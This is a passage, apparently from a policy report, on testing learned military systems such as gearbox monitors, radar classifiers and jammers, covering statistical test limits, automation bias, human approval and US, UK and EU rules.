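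Fast checks raise the share of warnings that are correct, but an operator still cannot be sure of any one warning. In the earlier example, the classifier produced 15 correct warnings and 24 false ones for every 100 unfamiliar radars in wartime. If the fast checks removed 40% of the false warnings and 5% of the correct ones, about half of the remaining warnings would be correct. On a peacetime patrol, where only one unfamiliar radar in 100 is hostile, about one in 26 of the warnings remaining after the same checks would be correct.

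## How much can testing show before and after a system is fielded?

An operator who checks a warning relies on figures measured earlier, such as the share of failing gearboxes a borescope finds, or how often a classifier labels harmless radars as threats. Engineers estimate a model's error rates by running it on cases they kept out of its training and whose answers they know. Whether those rates hold on a real aircraft depends largely on which cases they kept out.

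### Splitting the data

Suppose engineers take 1,000 vibration readings from each of 20 gearboxes, at one-minute intervals, and set aside a random fifth of the readings for testing. About 96% of the test readings will have a nearly identical reading in the training data, taken a minute earlier or later. A model could score almost perfectly by finding the most similar training reading and copying its label, but still be useless on a gearbox that was not among the 20.

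Splitting by gearbox prevents this. The engineers train on 16 gearboxes, test on the other four, and repeat the process five times so that each gearbox serves once as a test. Other splits suit other uses:

| What engineers keep out of training | Use that the test resembles |
|---|---|
| Whole aircraft | Monitoring an aircraft new to the model |
| A whole unit | Moving the model to a squadron with other habits and missions |
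| The latest months | Using the model next year |
| Whole types of emitter | Meeting a radar that nobody has recorded |
| A receiver | Fitting the classifier to another aircraft |
| A place | Flying near another coast |

Splitting the data by date matters because conditions can change for all the equipment at once. If a new kind of bearing entered service in March, a model trained on April's records and tested on February's would have information that nobody had in February. A model can also pass one of these tests and fail another, as Al-Shawabka and colleagues' networks did when tested on the same radios on a different day.

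Engineers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The department warns that if the test data are too similar to the training data, the result may not apply to new conditions, and that if they are too different, the model may fail without anyone learning much from the failure. Researchers are still working on ways to measure that similarity.

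The guidebook lists partitioning as the last step in preparing data, after augmentation, which can include making altered copies of real examples. Engineers who follow that order should put all the copies of a recording in the same partition. If they make five noisy copies of each radar pulse and then split the pulses at random, most test pulses will have a near-copy in the training data.

A test set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose they test 20 versions of a classifier on the same 100 signals, and each version's true accuracy is 80%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will score about 87% by luck, and the developers will choose that one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires an independent test set that developers never receive. The set must include unfamiliar examples and share no "common instance" with the other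 data. Two readings taken a minute apart are different instances, so a test set could meet this requirement and still contain near-copies of the other data.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies:

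(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A few failures raise the number further:

| Failures during the test | Trials for a bound of 1% | Trials for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | Trials for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
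|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

A test range that managed 20 jamming runs a day would finish 300 in 15 days, but 30,000 would take more than four years. Testing a gearbox monitor is limited by the number of failing gearboxes. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of them, engineers need about 300 failing gearboxes and no misses. If two gearboxes a month approach failure in a fleet of 1,000, collecting 300 cases would take more than 12 years.

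The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers try a classifier against ten radars, 30 times each, and it makes no mistakes. If it gives the same result every time it meets a given radar, the repeats add almost nothing, and the testers effectively have ten trials. The exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is then 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

Above all, the bound covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. If one mission in ten takes place in conditions they left out, the overall failure rate could be about 11% even after 300 trials without a failure, because the system might fail on all of those missions. The earlier ORACLE test at intermediate distances showed that testers cannot safely assume that performance between two tested conditions lies between the two results. The Department of Defense therefore advises in its guidebook that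 learned systems may need test points that are closer together and cover a wider range than usual.

### From simulation to the open-air range

Testers usually start with simulation, where trials are cheap, and add real equipment in stages. Each stage can reveal faults that earlier stages could not.

| Stage | What testers can learn | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software behaves in thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Anything in the real world that the programmers left out |
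| Recorded signals | Whether the software copes with real interference, fading and reflections | How an opponent would react to its responses |
| Hardware in a laboratory | Delays and faults in the actual receiver, computer and transmitter | Terrain, weather and the demands on a crew in flight |
| Open-air range | How the whole system and its crew perform in flight | Threats that the range cannot imitate, and techniques that the service wants to hide |
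| Silent running in service | How often the outputs are right in ordinary use | How people respond to the outputs, and conditions in war |

A simulation is most useful when it runs the system's actual software in real time. The Department of Defense warns that other simulations may miss important failures, and that the government needs to have bought the rights to use the software this way. Small errors in when simulated inputs arrive can also change a learned system's behaviour. Testers therefore have to repeat some of the simulated trials with real equipment and compare the results, which costs money. In fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office rejected one test plan and one programme's master plan because they lacked the resources to validate their simulations (DOT&E, *FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026).

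Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answer, by changing an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. Engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, doubling the strength of an entire radar pulse should not make a model relabel a harbour radar as a missile battery. A rise in vibration, with everything else unchanged, should not lower a gearbox's estimated chance of failure. A model can pass such tests and still be wrong, because they check only whether its outputs are consistent with one another.

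The next stage of testing requires recordings of radar signals. Fountain and Humbert (2021), in *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, describe equipment from their employer, Rohde & Schwarz, that can record a band one gigahertz wide for about three and a half hours. A radar that hopped outside the band would leave gaps in the recording. A recorded radar also cannot change its mode in response to jamming, so a playback can test a classifier but not a jammer's choice of responses. Rohde & Schwarz also propose a closed-loop laboratory setup, in which a signal generator feeds radio signals to the equipment under test and an analyser captures what that equipment transmits in reply. Testers can then measure the delay between signal and response. They still have to program how the simulated radar reacts, and they have to guess if they have never jammed the real one.

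No stage of testing can include an opponent's actual wartime reserve modes unless someone has obtained them. As a partial substitute, testers can leave one known type of radar out of the training data, test the classifier on it, and repeat this for each type. They can also ask a separate team to invent signals and keep them secret from the developers. But even if a classifier correctly reports all ten radars in such a test as unfamiliar, the upper bound on its failure rate is again 26%. That bound also assumes that the next unfamiliar radar comes from the same population as the ten. This assumption may not hold for a reserve mode, because an opponent designs it to be unlike anything others have recorded.

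### Published results from electronic warfare tests

Secrecy restricts open-air testing, the most realistic stage, more than any other. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’* reports that the Pentagon's test director found the F-15's new electronic warfare suite, EPAWSS, effective in operational use. But testers could not push the suite to its limits, partly because of the test ranges and partly because the Air Force did not want to reveal in open-air tests what it could do. Anyone close enough can record a transmission, so a service that tests its best techniques in the open may no longer be able to use them.

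The Navy's Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, used on the EA-18G Growler, had more mixed results. FlightGlobal quotes the test office's finding that it performed as well as the older jammer, and sometimes better, against the threats on open-air ranges. But the office judged it unsuitable for operational missions at that point, mainly because it was unreliable. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related* reports that after further testing in fiscal year 2024, the office still could not draw definite conclusions about effectiveness or suitability, and that the remaining reliability problems were in the software.

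These results concern only whether the equipment worked, but they are relevant to learned systems because a cognitive jammer would face the same range limits and need software at least as complicated. Public findings leave out classified details, so an outsider cannot tell how many kinds of radar the testers used or how they measured the effect.

### Silent running beside existing practice

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about aircraft in service, but mechanics do not see them and work as usual. Engineers later compare the predictions with what happened. Because nobody removes a gearbox in response to a warning, the warnings do not affect the outcomes used to judge them.

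Suppose 12 gearboxes in the fleet fail or prove to be damaged during a six-month trial, and the model flags 11 of them in time. The estimated catch rate is 92%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. Engineers would learn much more about false alarms, since the model would have produced about 60. A service could already use those figures to judge whether it had enough spares and mechanics to act on the warnings.

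When engineers test a model without showing its predictions to mechanics, it may predict an imminent failure that could kill a crew. The engineers need a rule, agreed in advance, for when to disclose such a prediction and order an inspection. They should choose that threshold carefully, because once a part is repaired, nobody can observe whether it would have failed as predicted. They also have to allow for the same gap in the data when mechanics replace gearboxes on schedule.

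A radar classifier can also run silently. The crew would use the threat library, and analysts would later compare the classifier's hidden labels with other intelligence. A jammer cannot run this way because it must transmit to get a reaction it can learn from. On peacetime patrols, even a classifier will mostly pick up signals that opponents are willing to reveal.

When users begin to see the outputs, the Department of Defense recommends fielding the system in phases, starting, for example, with selected users. Testers can then also study how people respond to the outputs, which a silent trial leaves out. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A more accurate monitor could keep fewer aircraft flying than a less accurate one if mechanics distrusted it or could not get spares.

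### Monitoring after fielding

Testers cannot sample conditions that do not exist yet, so a service has to keep measuring after fielding a system. Engineers call this later distribution shift "drift" and can look for it by comparing recent inputs with the test data.

Suppose healthy gearboxes in the test data had an average vibration of 1.0 g, with a standard deviation of 0.2 g between gearboxes. The average for a squadron's 25 gearboxes should normally be within about 0.08 g of that. If it rises to 1.2 g, something has changed, perhaps the climate, the missions or a batch of sensors. As in the earlier supply-chain study, the comparison does not show whether the predictions have become worse, or by how much.

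To find that out, engineers have to check predictions against later inspections, which is slow. The detector in the earlier example gives about 12 warnings a month, of which 16% are true. Suppose that share falls by half. Over six months, mechanics would find about six damaged gearboxes among the 72 they removed, instead of 11 or 12. Even if the share had not fallen, chance would produce a result that low about one time in 20, so six months is roughly the minimum for noticing the change. If the depot takes two months to open a gearbox, engineers would have to wait eight months. Radar labels are even harder to check, because analysts can confirm only some of them after the mission.

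The service should decide beforehand what result will lead it to retrain or withdraw the model. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria for further testing after fielding, and requires testers to support timely detection of drift and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but if desert sand caused it, the earlier version will probably have the same fault, and mechanics would do better to go back to the ordinary maintenance schedule.

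Engineers can return to an earlier version of a model only if they have saved its weights, its thresholds and the software around it. Storing the training data is not enough, because training twice on the same data can produce two different models. Engineers also need to record which version made each prediction. They should test the copy installed on the aircraft, because a model compressed to fit the aircraft's computer may behave differently from the one they tested in the laboratory.

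### Retesting a system that has changed

A test result describes the version that was tested. If engineers retrain the model after the test, the 300 clean trials no longer support the 1% bound unless there is another reason to think the new version behaves like the old one.

Engineers usually check an update by regression testing, in which they run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Fountain and Humbert recommend automating this for electronic warfare. Suppose the old classifier labels 950 of 1,000 stored signals correctly and the new one labels 960 correctly. The new version might have corrected 40 errors and introduced 30. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. If all 30 new errors were on signals from missile batteries, the crew would be worse off with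 the new version despite its higher score.

Engineers can rerun stored cases overnight, but they cannot repeat 300 flights on a range that quickly. A service that retrained its model every week would have a new version before testers had finished flight-testing the last one. It could rerun the stored cases after every update, and repeat the flights only when an update changes the model substantially or extends it to new missions. It would also need to keep adding unseen cases, or the developers would gradually fit their model to the stored ones.

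A jammer that learns in flight can change after every trial, so testers have to evaluate the learning process, as Haigh argues. They can treat a whole simulated mission as one trial, in which the software starts in its take-off state and learns against a simulated opponent. At the end, they record what it has learned. If none of 300 varied missions ends with the jammer set to choose a useless response, the rate of such failures is probably below 1%, but only against opponents like the simulated ones.

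Fixed limits on a jammer are easier to test than choices that change as it learns. If engineers allow the jammer only 50 responses, testers can measure the interference from each one, and those measurements remain valid whichever response the jammer learns to choose. Engineers may also be able to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property, such as never ordering a transmission on a prohibited frequency, whatever its inputs. Where formal methods apply, the Department of Defense considers them more convincing than trials. But the proof would cover only the software, and the transmitter could still leak energy into neighbouring frequencies.

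### Official test guidance and its gaps

US guidance distinguishes developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix faults, from operational testing, which evaluates whether a system works in realistic military use. The 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing of AI, and the 2024 manual sets binding procedures for operational testing. Another guidebook, dated September 2025, covers autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025).

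The department acknowledges in the first guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It says this is because models are sensitive to small changes in input, no theory predicts their behaviour between test points, and frequent retraining makes fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". It advises involving testers from the start of development and drawing on more kinds of evidence, which it expects to raise costs and lengthen schedules.

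Official guidance is weakest for systems that use reinforcement learning, the method behind many experimental jammers. The Department of Defense manual gives cognitive electronic attack as an example of what testing may cover, but it does not apply to reinforcement learning. The department plans to extend the manual when test procedures mature, and has left a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a later edition of the developmental guidebook. The existing manual fits a predictive maintenance model trained on labelled records much better, because it focuses on supervised learning.

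The department required the services to verify and validate the data and models they used, but as of February 2025 the services had not published procedures for doing so with machine learning.

### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) approves test plans for major weapons and reports independently to Congress. In May 2025, the Defense Secretary ordered it to cut its civilian staff. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the US campaign group POGO, says the order removed more than half the staff and ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had often supplied expertise the office lacked.

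GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff identified gaps in electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversaw had ranged from 237 to 266 since fiscal year 2021, but it fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of that fall came from removing programmes that had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so not all of it represents lost scrutiny.

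DOT&E's own figures do not yet show a decline in test quality. It judged testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported in fiscal year 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. These results were similar to those of the previous nine years. But that fiscal year ended only four months after the order, and much of the testing would have been planned or done before it. In ten of its 28 reports on individual systems, the office did not have enough data for a full assessment. It still reports on several electronic warfare programmes, including the Next Generation Jammer and the EA-37B jamming aircraft.

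The shortage matters particularly for weapons on faster acquisition routes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes one such route, the middle tier, as a way to bypass traditional processes and field new capabilities quickly. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes. It also asked whether the department needs its own repository for digital test data, which a contractor now manages, and more secure workspace for classified programmes. Both would help with learned electronic warfare systems, since testers need old results to evaluate each new version and much of the work is secret.

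Testing need not always delay fielding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and made 13 recommendations. Repeated testing suits software that engineers keep retraining, but each round needs people who can judge whether the test signals resemble a real opponent's.

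## Does human approval make these systems safer, and what do the rules require?

A person can stop a wrong output only if they have time to examine it, evidence besides the output itself, and the authority to refuse it. A mechanic with six hours before a flight may have all three, while an aircrew with ten seconds to respond to a radar label may have the authority but not the time or the evidence.

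### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People can approve each output before it is used, supervise the system and stop it if it goes wrong, or set limits beforehand and let it work within them. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that military discussions often call such arrangements human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop, but that these terms are not universally agreed legal categories.

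| Decision | Approving each output | Supervising with power to stop | Setting limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to replace a gearbox | Practical, since a mechanic usually has hours or days | Practical, by pausing orders if too many removed gearboxes prove sound | Practical, by fixing the alarm threshold and the parts the model covers |
| Label for an unfamiliar emitter | Practical for a few important labels, but not for every signal near a busy coast | Limited, because a wrong label looks like a right one | Practical, by making the system abstain on unfamiliar signals |
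| Jamming response | Practical for the decision to start, but not for each pulse | Possible, but only after some harmful pulses have gone out | Practical, by fixing frequencies, directions, power and duration |

If a jammer responds to each of a radar's 1,000 pulses a second, it will send 3,000 responses in the three seconds a crew member might take to notice interference on an allied radio and switch the jammer off. The crew may never notice interference with satellite navigation, so having a person approve the start of jamming cannot replace limits set before the mission.

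### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both errors with students in a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

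Professional experience does not reliably prevent this. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other engine indications were normal. The experiment was small and used one kind of warning, and shutting down an engine that might be on fire is an understandable mistake. But the radiologists described earlier also accepted more than four in ten of an AI system's wrong outputs while looking at the X-rays.

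Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to electronic warfare in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so mechanics and aircrew may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a short introductory course could make overreliance worse.

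### Ignoring alarms that are often false

People can also make the opposite mistake. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, had students respond to alarms while working on another task. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, so if a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter of all the alarms.

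In the earlier gearbox example, 16% of the detector's warnings are true. If mechanics responded in the same way and could not tell true warnings from false ones, they would act on 16% of all warnings, and 84% of the failing gearboxes that the detector had flagged would stay in service.

Air traffic controllers did better. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, all from actual operations. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded late. They had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

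The controllers could judge whether an alert was true by looking at the aircraft on their own displays. The students had no such check, and neither did the Osprey crew who received chip warnings from inside a closed gearbox. This suggests that giving people another way to check an alarm may be as effective at keeping them from ignoring it as making the alarm more accurate.

The GAO audit notes that predictive maintenance depends partly on maintainers' willingness to act on prompts. A service should score maintainers' decisions against what the inspections found, because measuring the share of prompts they follow would also reward them for accepting wrong ones.

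### Losing the skill to disagree

An approver who rarely does the task without help may lose the ability to notice errors. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. A person needs these latter skills to judge whether an automated system is right.

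A more recent study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), found signs of skill loss in experienced doctors in Poland. Before their hospitals introduced an AI aid, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the aid. The study did not assign patients or periods at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

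The Atlantic Council study also warns that military staff could lose skills as they delegate more tasks to machines. Gearbox inspection and signal analysis could be vulnerable because people already get little practice with rare faults and unfamiliar radars. A service could have mechanics and analysts judge some cases before seeing the model's answer, and use the same cases to measure the model's errors.

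### When the approver sees only the model's summary

Suppose a classifier gives 100 warnings of missile batteries, each with a stated probability of 94%, and half are wrong. If the crew see only the warning and the probability, they can't tell which warnings are wrong. If they reject 20 at random, they will on average approve 40 correct warnings and 40 wrong ones, so half of the approved warnings will still be wrong.

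Now suppose that the crew also has bearings from another aircraft, which contradict 60% of the wrong warnings and 10% of the correct ones. If the crew rejects the contradicted warnings, it approves 45 correct and 20 wrong ones, so the bearings raise the share that is correct to 69%. If the stated probabilities varied and were higher for warnings more likely to be correct, the crew could reject warnings with low probabilities, but software could apply that rule without the crew.

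Several sources can agree and still mislead an approver. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger officer in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

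No learned system was involved. Ramos argues that people should keep the decision to kill, but he also thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His account supports showing approvers evidence that might contradict the recommendation. A summary that merges everything into one score can hide that evidence.

### The dispute over speed

Haigh argued at a conference of electronic warfare specialists that electronic warfare systems should have more freedom to decide. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* quotes her as saying that "novel emitters can be lethal in sub-minute time frames". She objected to people who say they will never let AI make decisions in the field, and pointed out that the Kalman filter, which armed forces already use, is a form of machine learning.

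A Kalman filter estimates something that changes, such as an aircraft's position, by combining a prediction with a new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction's error, and R is the variance of the measurement's error. If the prediction is typically off by 100 metres and the measurement by 50, K is 10,000 / 12,500, or 0.8, so the new estimate moves four-fifths of the way from the prediction to the measurement. The formula has the same form as the jammer's rule for updating its estimates of success, with K in place of the step size, which supports Haigh's comparison.

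Sceptics can reply that engineers know much more about the filter's errors. If its assumptions hold, the variance after each update is (1 − K) × P, which gives a typical error of about 45 metres here. Engineers can calculate that before the flight. During the flight, they can check the assumptions by comparing each measurement with the prediction. The two should differ by less than about 220 metres 95% of the time, so frequent larger differences mean that something is wrong.

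A jammer that learns from a proxy reward may pass a similar check while failing at its task. In the earlier example, it correctly predicted that response B would earn a reward 70% of the time, but B worked only 30% of the time. The comparison with a Kalman filter therefore doesn't justify trusting the jammer's estimates. The sceptics' argument also has limits, because a filter can go wrong too, for instance if an aircraft turns in a way the filter's model did not allow for.

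The need for speed justifies delegating some decisions more than others. Nobody can approve a response to each radar pulse, but if a new radar can be lethal within a minute, a crew could still spend ten seconds deciding whether to start jamming. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the radar is to be hostile.

In the earlier example, after fast automatic checks, about half of the warnings were correct in wartime and one in 26 was correct on a peacetime patrol. Suppose that, if the radar is hostile, waiting ten seconds adds two percentage points to the chance of losing a $100 million aircraft. Suppose also that wrongly jamming a harmless radar costs $1 million, and that a crew with independent evidence prevents half of those mistakes without rejecting any correct warnings.

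| | Average cost of waiting, per warning | Average saving from the crew's decision, per warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Peacetime patrol | $77,000 | $481,000 |

With these invented figures, the air force should let the system start jamming by itself in wartime but require approval in peacetime. If the crew see only the model's summary and prevent no mistakes, waiting for approval has a cost and no benefit in war or peace. A peacetime mistake that started a crisis would cost far more than $1 million, which strengthens the case for requiring approval in peacetime.

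Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude and the open ocean. But an aircraft in an empty sky can still receive pulses from many radars, ships and radios, so the radio spectrum near a coast may be too cluttered for his argument to apply.

### US rules on predictive maintenance

Instruction 4151.22, the Department of Defense's *Condition-Based Maintenance Plus for Materiel Maintenance* (2020), directs the services to use condition monitoring and prediction where these improve availability or reduce costs. It does not require anyone to approve a prediction before mechanics act on it, and it sets no limit on false alarms or misses. It mentions AI and machine learning only as examples of tools. In June 2026, a standards catalogue still listed the August 2020 version as current.

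The instruction does direct the services to measure results, including equipment availability, reliability, cost and the ratio of scheduled to unscheduled maintenance. False alarms can make that ratio look better by adding scheduled jobs, as in the earlier F/A-18 squadron example. The services would also need to count confirmed warnings and missed faults.

The instruction also requires equipment to collect, store and use condition data locally when connections are poor, which could help mechanics at sea or at a remote base check a warning. A later manual from the Department of Defense (2024) bases the approach on reliability-centred maintenance, in which engineers work out how a part can fail and what would happen if it did before they choose how to maintain it. They could use that analysis to decide which predictions a person must approve.

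Newer rules on AI-written software are stricter in one respect. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, people have had to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. An engineer would therefore have to approve an AI tool's change to a gearbox monitor's code. The rule covers software development, so it does not require a mechanic to approve the monitor's predictions.

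### US rules on jammers

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require human approval of each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the previous version, which, like the 2023 text, does not use the phrase "human in the loop".

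The directive's definitions roughly match the different forms of control. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if the operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

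A particular model of tank or aircraft does not count as a specific group of targets. By the same reasoning, a crew that approved jamming one radar at a known position would have selected a target, but if they allowed the jammer to attack any radar of a certain model, the jammer would be selecting its own targets and would therefore be autonomous.

The directive covers non-lethal force and non-kinetic force, which does not rely on physical impact. It therefore seems to apply to a jammer that counts as a weapon system, though it never mentions electronic attack by name. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment if they comply with a separate directive, 3000.03E. A jammer that attacks only radars may be exempt, depending on how officials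 apply 3000.03E.

The exemption removes the senior review, but not the requirements for realistic testing, legal review and controls that trained operators can understand. It would not cover software that used the same emitter label to launch a missile without an operator choosing the target. A receiver that only labels signals for a crew may fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapons.

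These rules are poorly suited to systems that learn in flight. A weapon that needed senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, but an exempt jammer would avoid both reviews. The directive also requires appropriate testing of changes made after initial operational testing, but it does not specify whether a jammer's new estimate after a single trial counts as a change.

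### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that orders the Defense Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department has since completed it. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest revision to January 2023.

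CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the new text treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, an emitter classifier that chose targets for other weapons could need the same scrutiny as those weapons. Just Security favors tightening the definitions over a complete rewrite, because people often confuse the existing terms.

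Congress has focused on lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of its use. A provision limited to lethal force would not cover most jamming, and Kelly's provision has no legal effect unless the bill becomes law.

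The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has also moved to speed up approval of equipment for stopping drones. A memorandum reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to document their reasons for any refusal. The services must not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials would have to decide when retraining a jammer that learns amounts to such a change. The memorandum also supports AI-driven software for coordinating government use of radio frequencies, which could help prevent interference with friendly equipment.

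### British and European rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers military AI more broadly than the US weapons directive. It requires teams to assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for overseeing this work. A gearbox monitor therefore needs an assessment even though it is not a weapon. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves officials to decide what involvement is appropriate for a jammer.

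The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private companies as well as armed forces, so a company that supplies a jammer only to air forces doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements for it. Engine-monitoring software sold to both airlines and air forces could still fall under the Act for its civilian use. An air force might then benefit from documents the supplier had to prepare for civilian customers.

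### Who answers for an error

When a wrong prediction leads a squadron to remove a sound gearbox, the squadron loses a spare and some working hours. Instruction 4151.22 makes the services, programme managers and the managers of each system's upkeep responsible for monitoring results, but it does not specify who is accountable for the prediction. A mechanic who follows a valid work order should not be held accountable for a threshold that someone else chose. The engineers and managers who set the threshold can see how many removed gearboxes turn out to be sound, so they are better placed to answer for the overall rate of wrong removals.

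When a model misses a fault, there may be no human approval involved, because the model gave no output for anyone to accept or reject. Managers who used the model to postpone scheduled inspections should be held responsible for that decision. If mechanics kept to the old schedule, the model changed nothing, and investigators would have to ask whether the schedule was adequate.

Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The service that developed the weapon must test it, train its operators and minimise failures. If a jammer disrupted a friendly system because a commander ignored a ban on jamming its frequency, the commander would be clearly at fault. If the jammer stayed within its limits and the limits were wrong, much of the responsibility would lie with the people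 who set and tested them.

Blaming the person nearest the event can hide such failures. Investigators criticised the Osprey pilot's decisions, although the programme office knew more about the danger than the pilot did. Ramos immediately told his commander that he was responsible for the mistake, but being willing to answer for it did not help him detect it beforehand.

Investigators also need records. If a jammer learned during a mission and nobody saved its estimates, investigators may not be able to tell why it used one response rather than another. The system should record the model version, the signals received, the limits in force, each response and what the crew saw on their display.

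### Contractors' control of data

A military service may be unable to investigate an error or check a warning if a contractor controls the data. Suppose the contractor's software displays "replace gearbox", but the contractor withholds the vibration recordings and the threshold that triggers the warning. Mechanics can inspect the gearbox, but engineers cannot recalculate the kurtosis of the vibration signal, look for a faulty sensor or run another model on the same readings. If the contractor changes the threshold, the squadron may get twice as many warnings without knowing why.

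Instruction 4151.22 directs programmes to buy sufficient data rights when a cost analysis supports this. If the rights cost too much, programmes must negotiate access during acquisition. They should accept proprietary data formats only as an exception. Under these rules, a service could still save money at purchase and lose the ability to check predictions for decades. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 goes further and requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain.

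The instruction also directs the services to use condition data to check warranty claims. This gives them another reason to hold the data, because a supplier that must pay for failed parts has a financial interest in the condition its software reports for those parts.

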